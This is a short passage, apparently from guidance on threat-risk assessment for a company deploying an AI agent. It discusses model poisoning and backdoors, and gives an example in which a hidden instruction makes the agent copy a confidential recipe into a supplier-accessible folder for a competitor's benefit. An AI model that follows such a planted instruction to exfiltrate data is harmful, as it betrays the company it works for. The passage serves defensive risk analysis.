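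The company can't inspect the model's training data, so it has to ask the developer about poisoning and limit what a backdoor could do. A joint analysis that starts only from physical harm would miss the competitor who wants the recipe. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent copy the recipe into a folder that suppliers can open. The security team is more likely to find this attack in its own threat-risk assessment.
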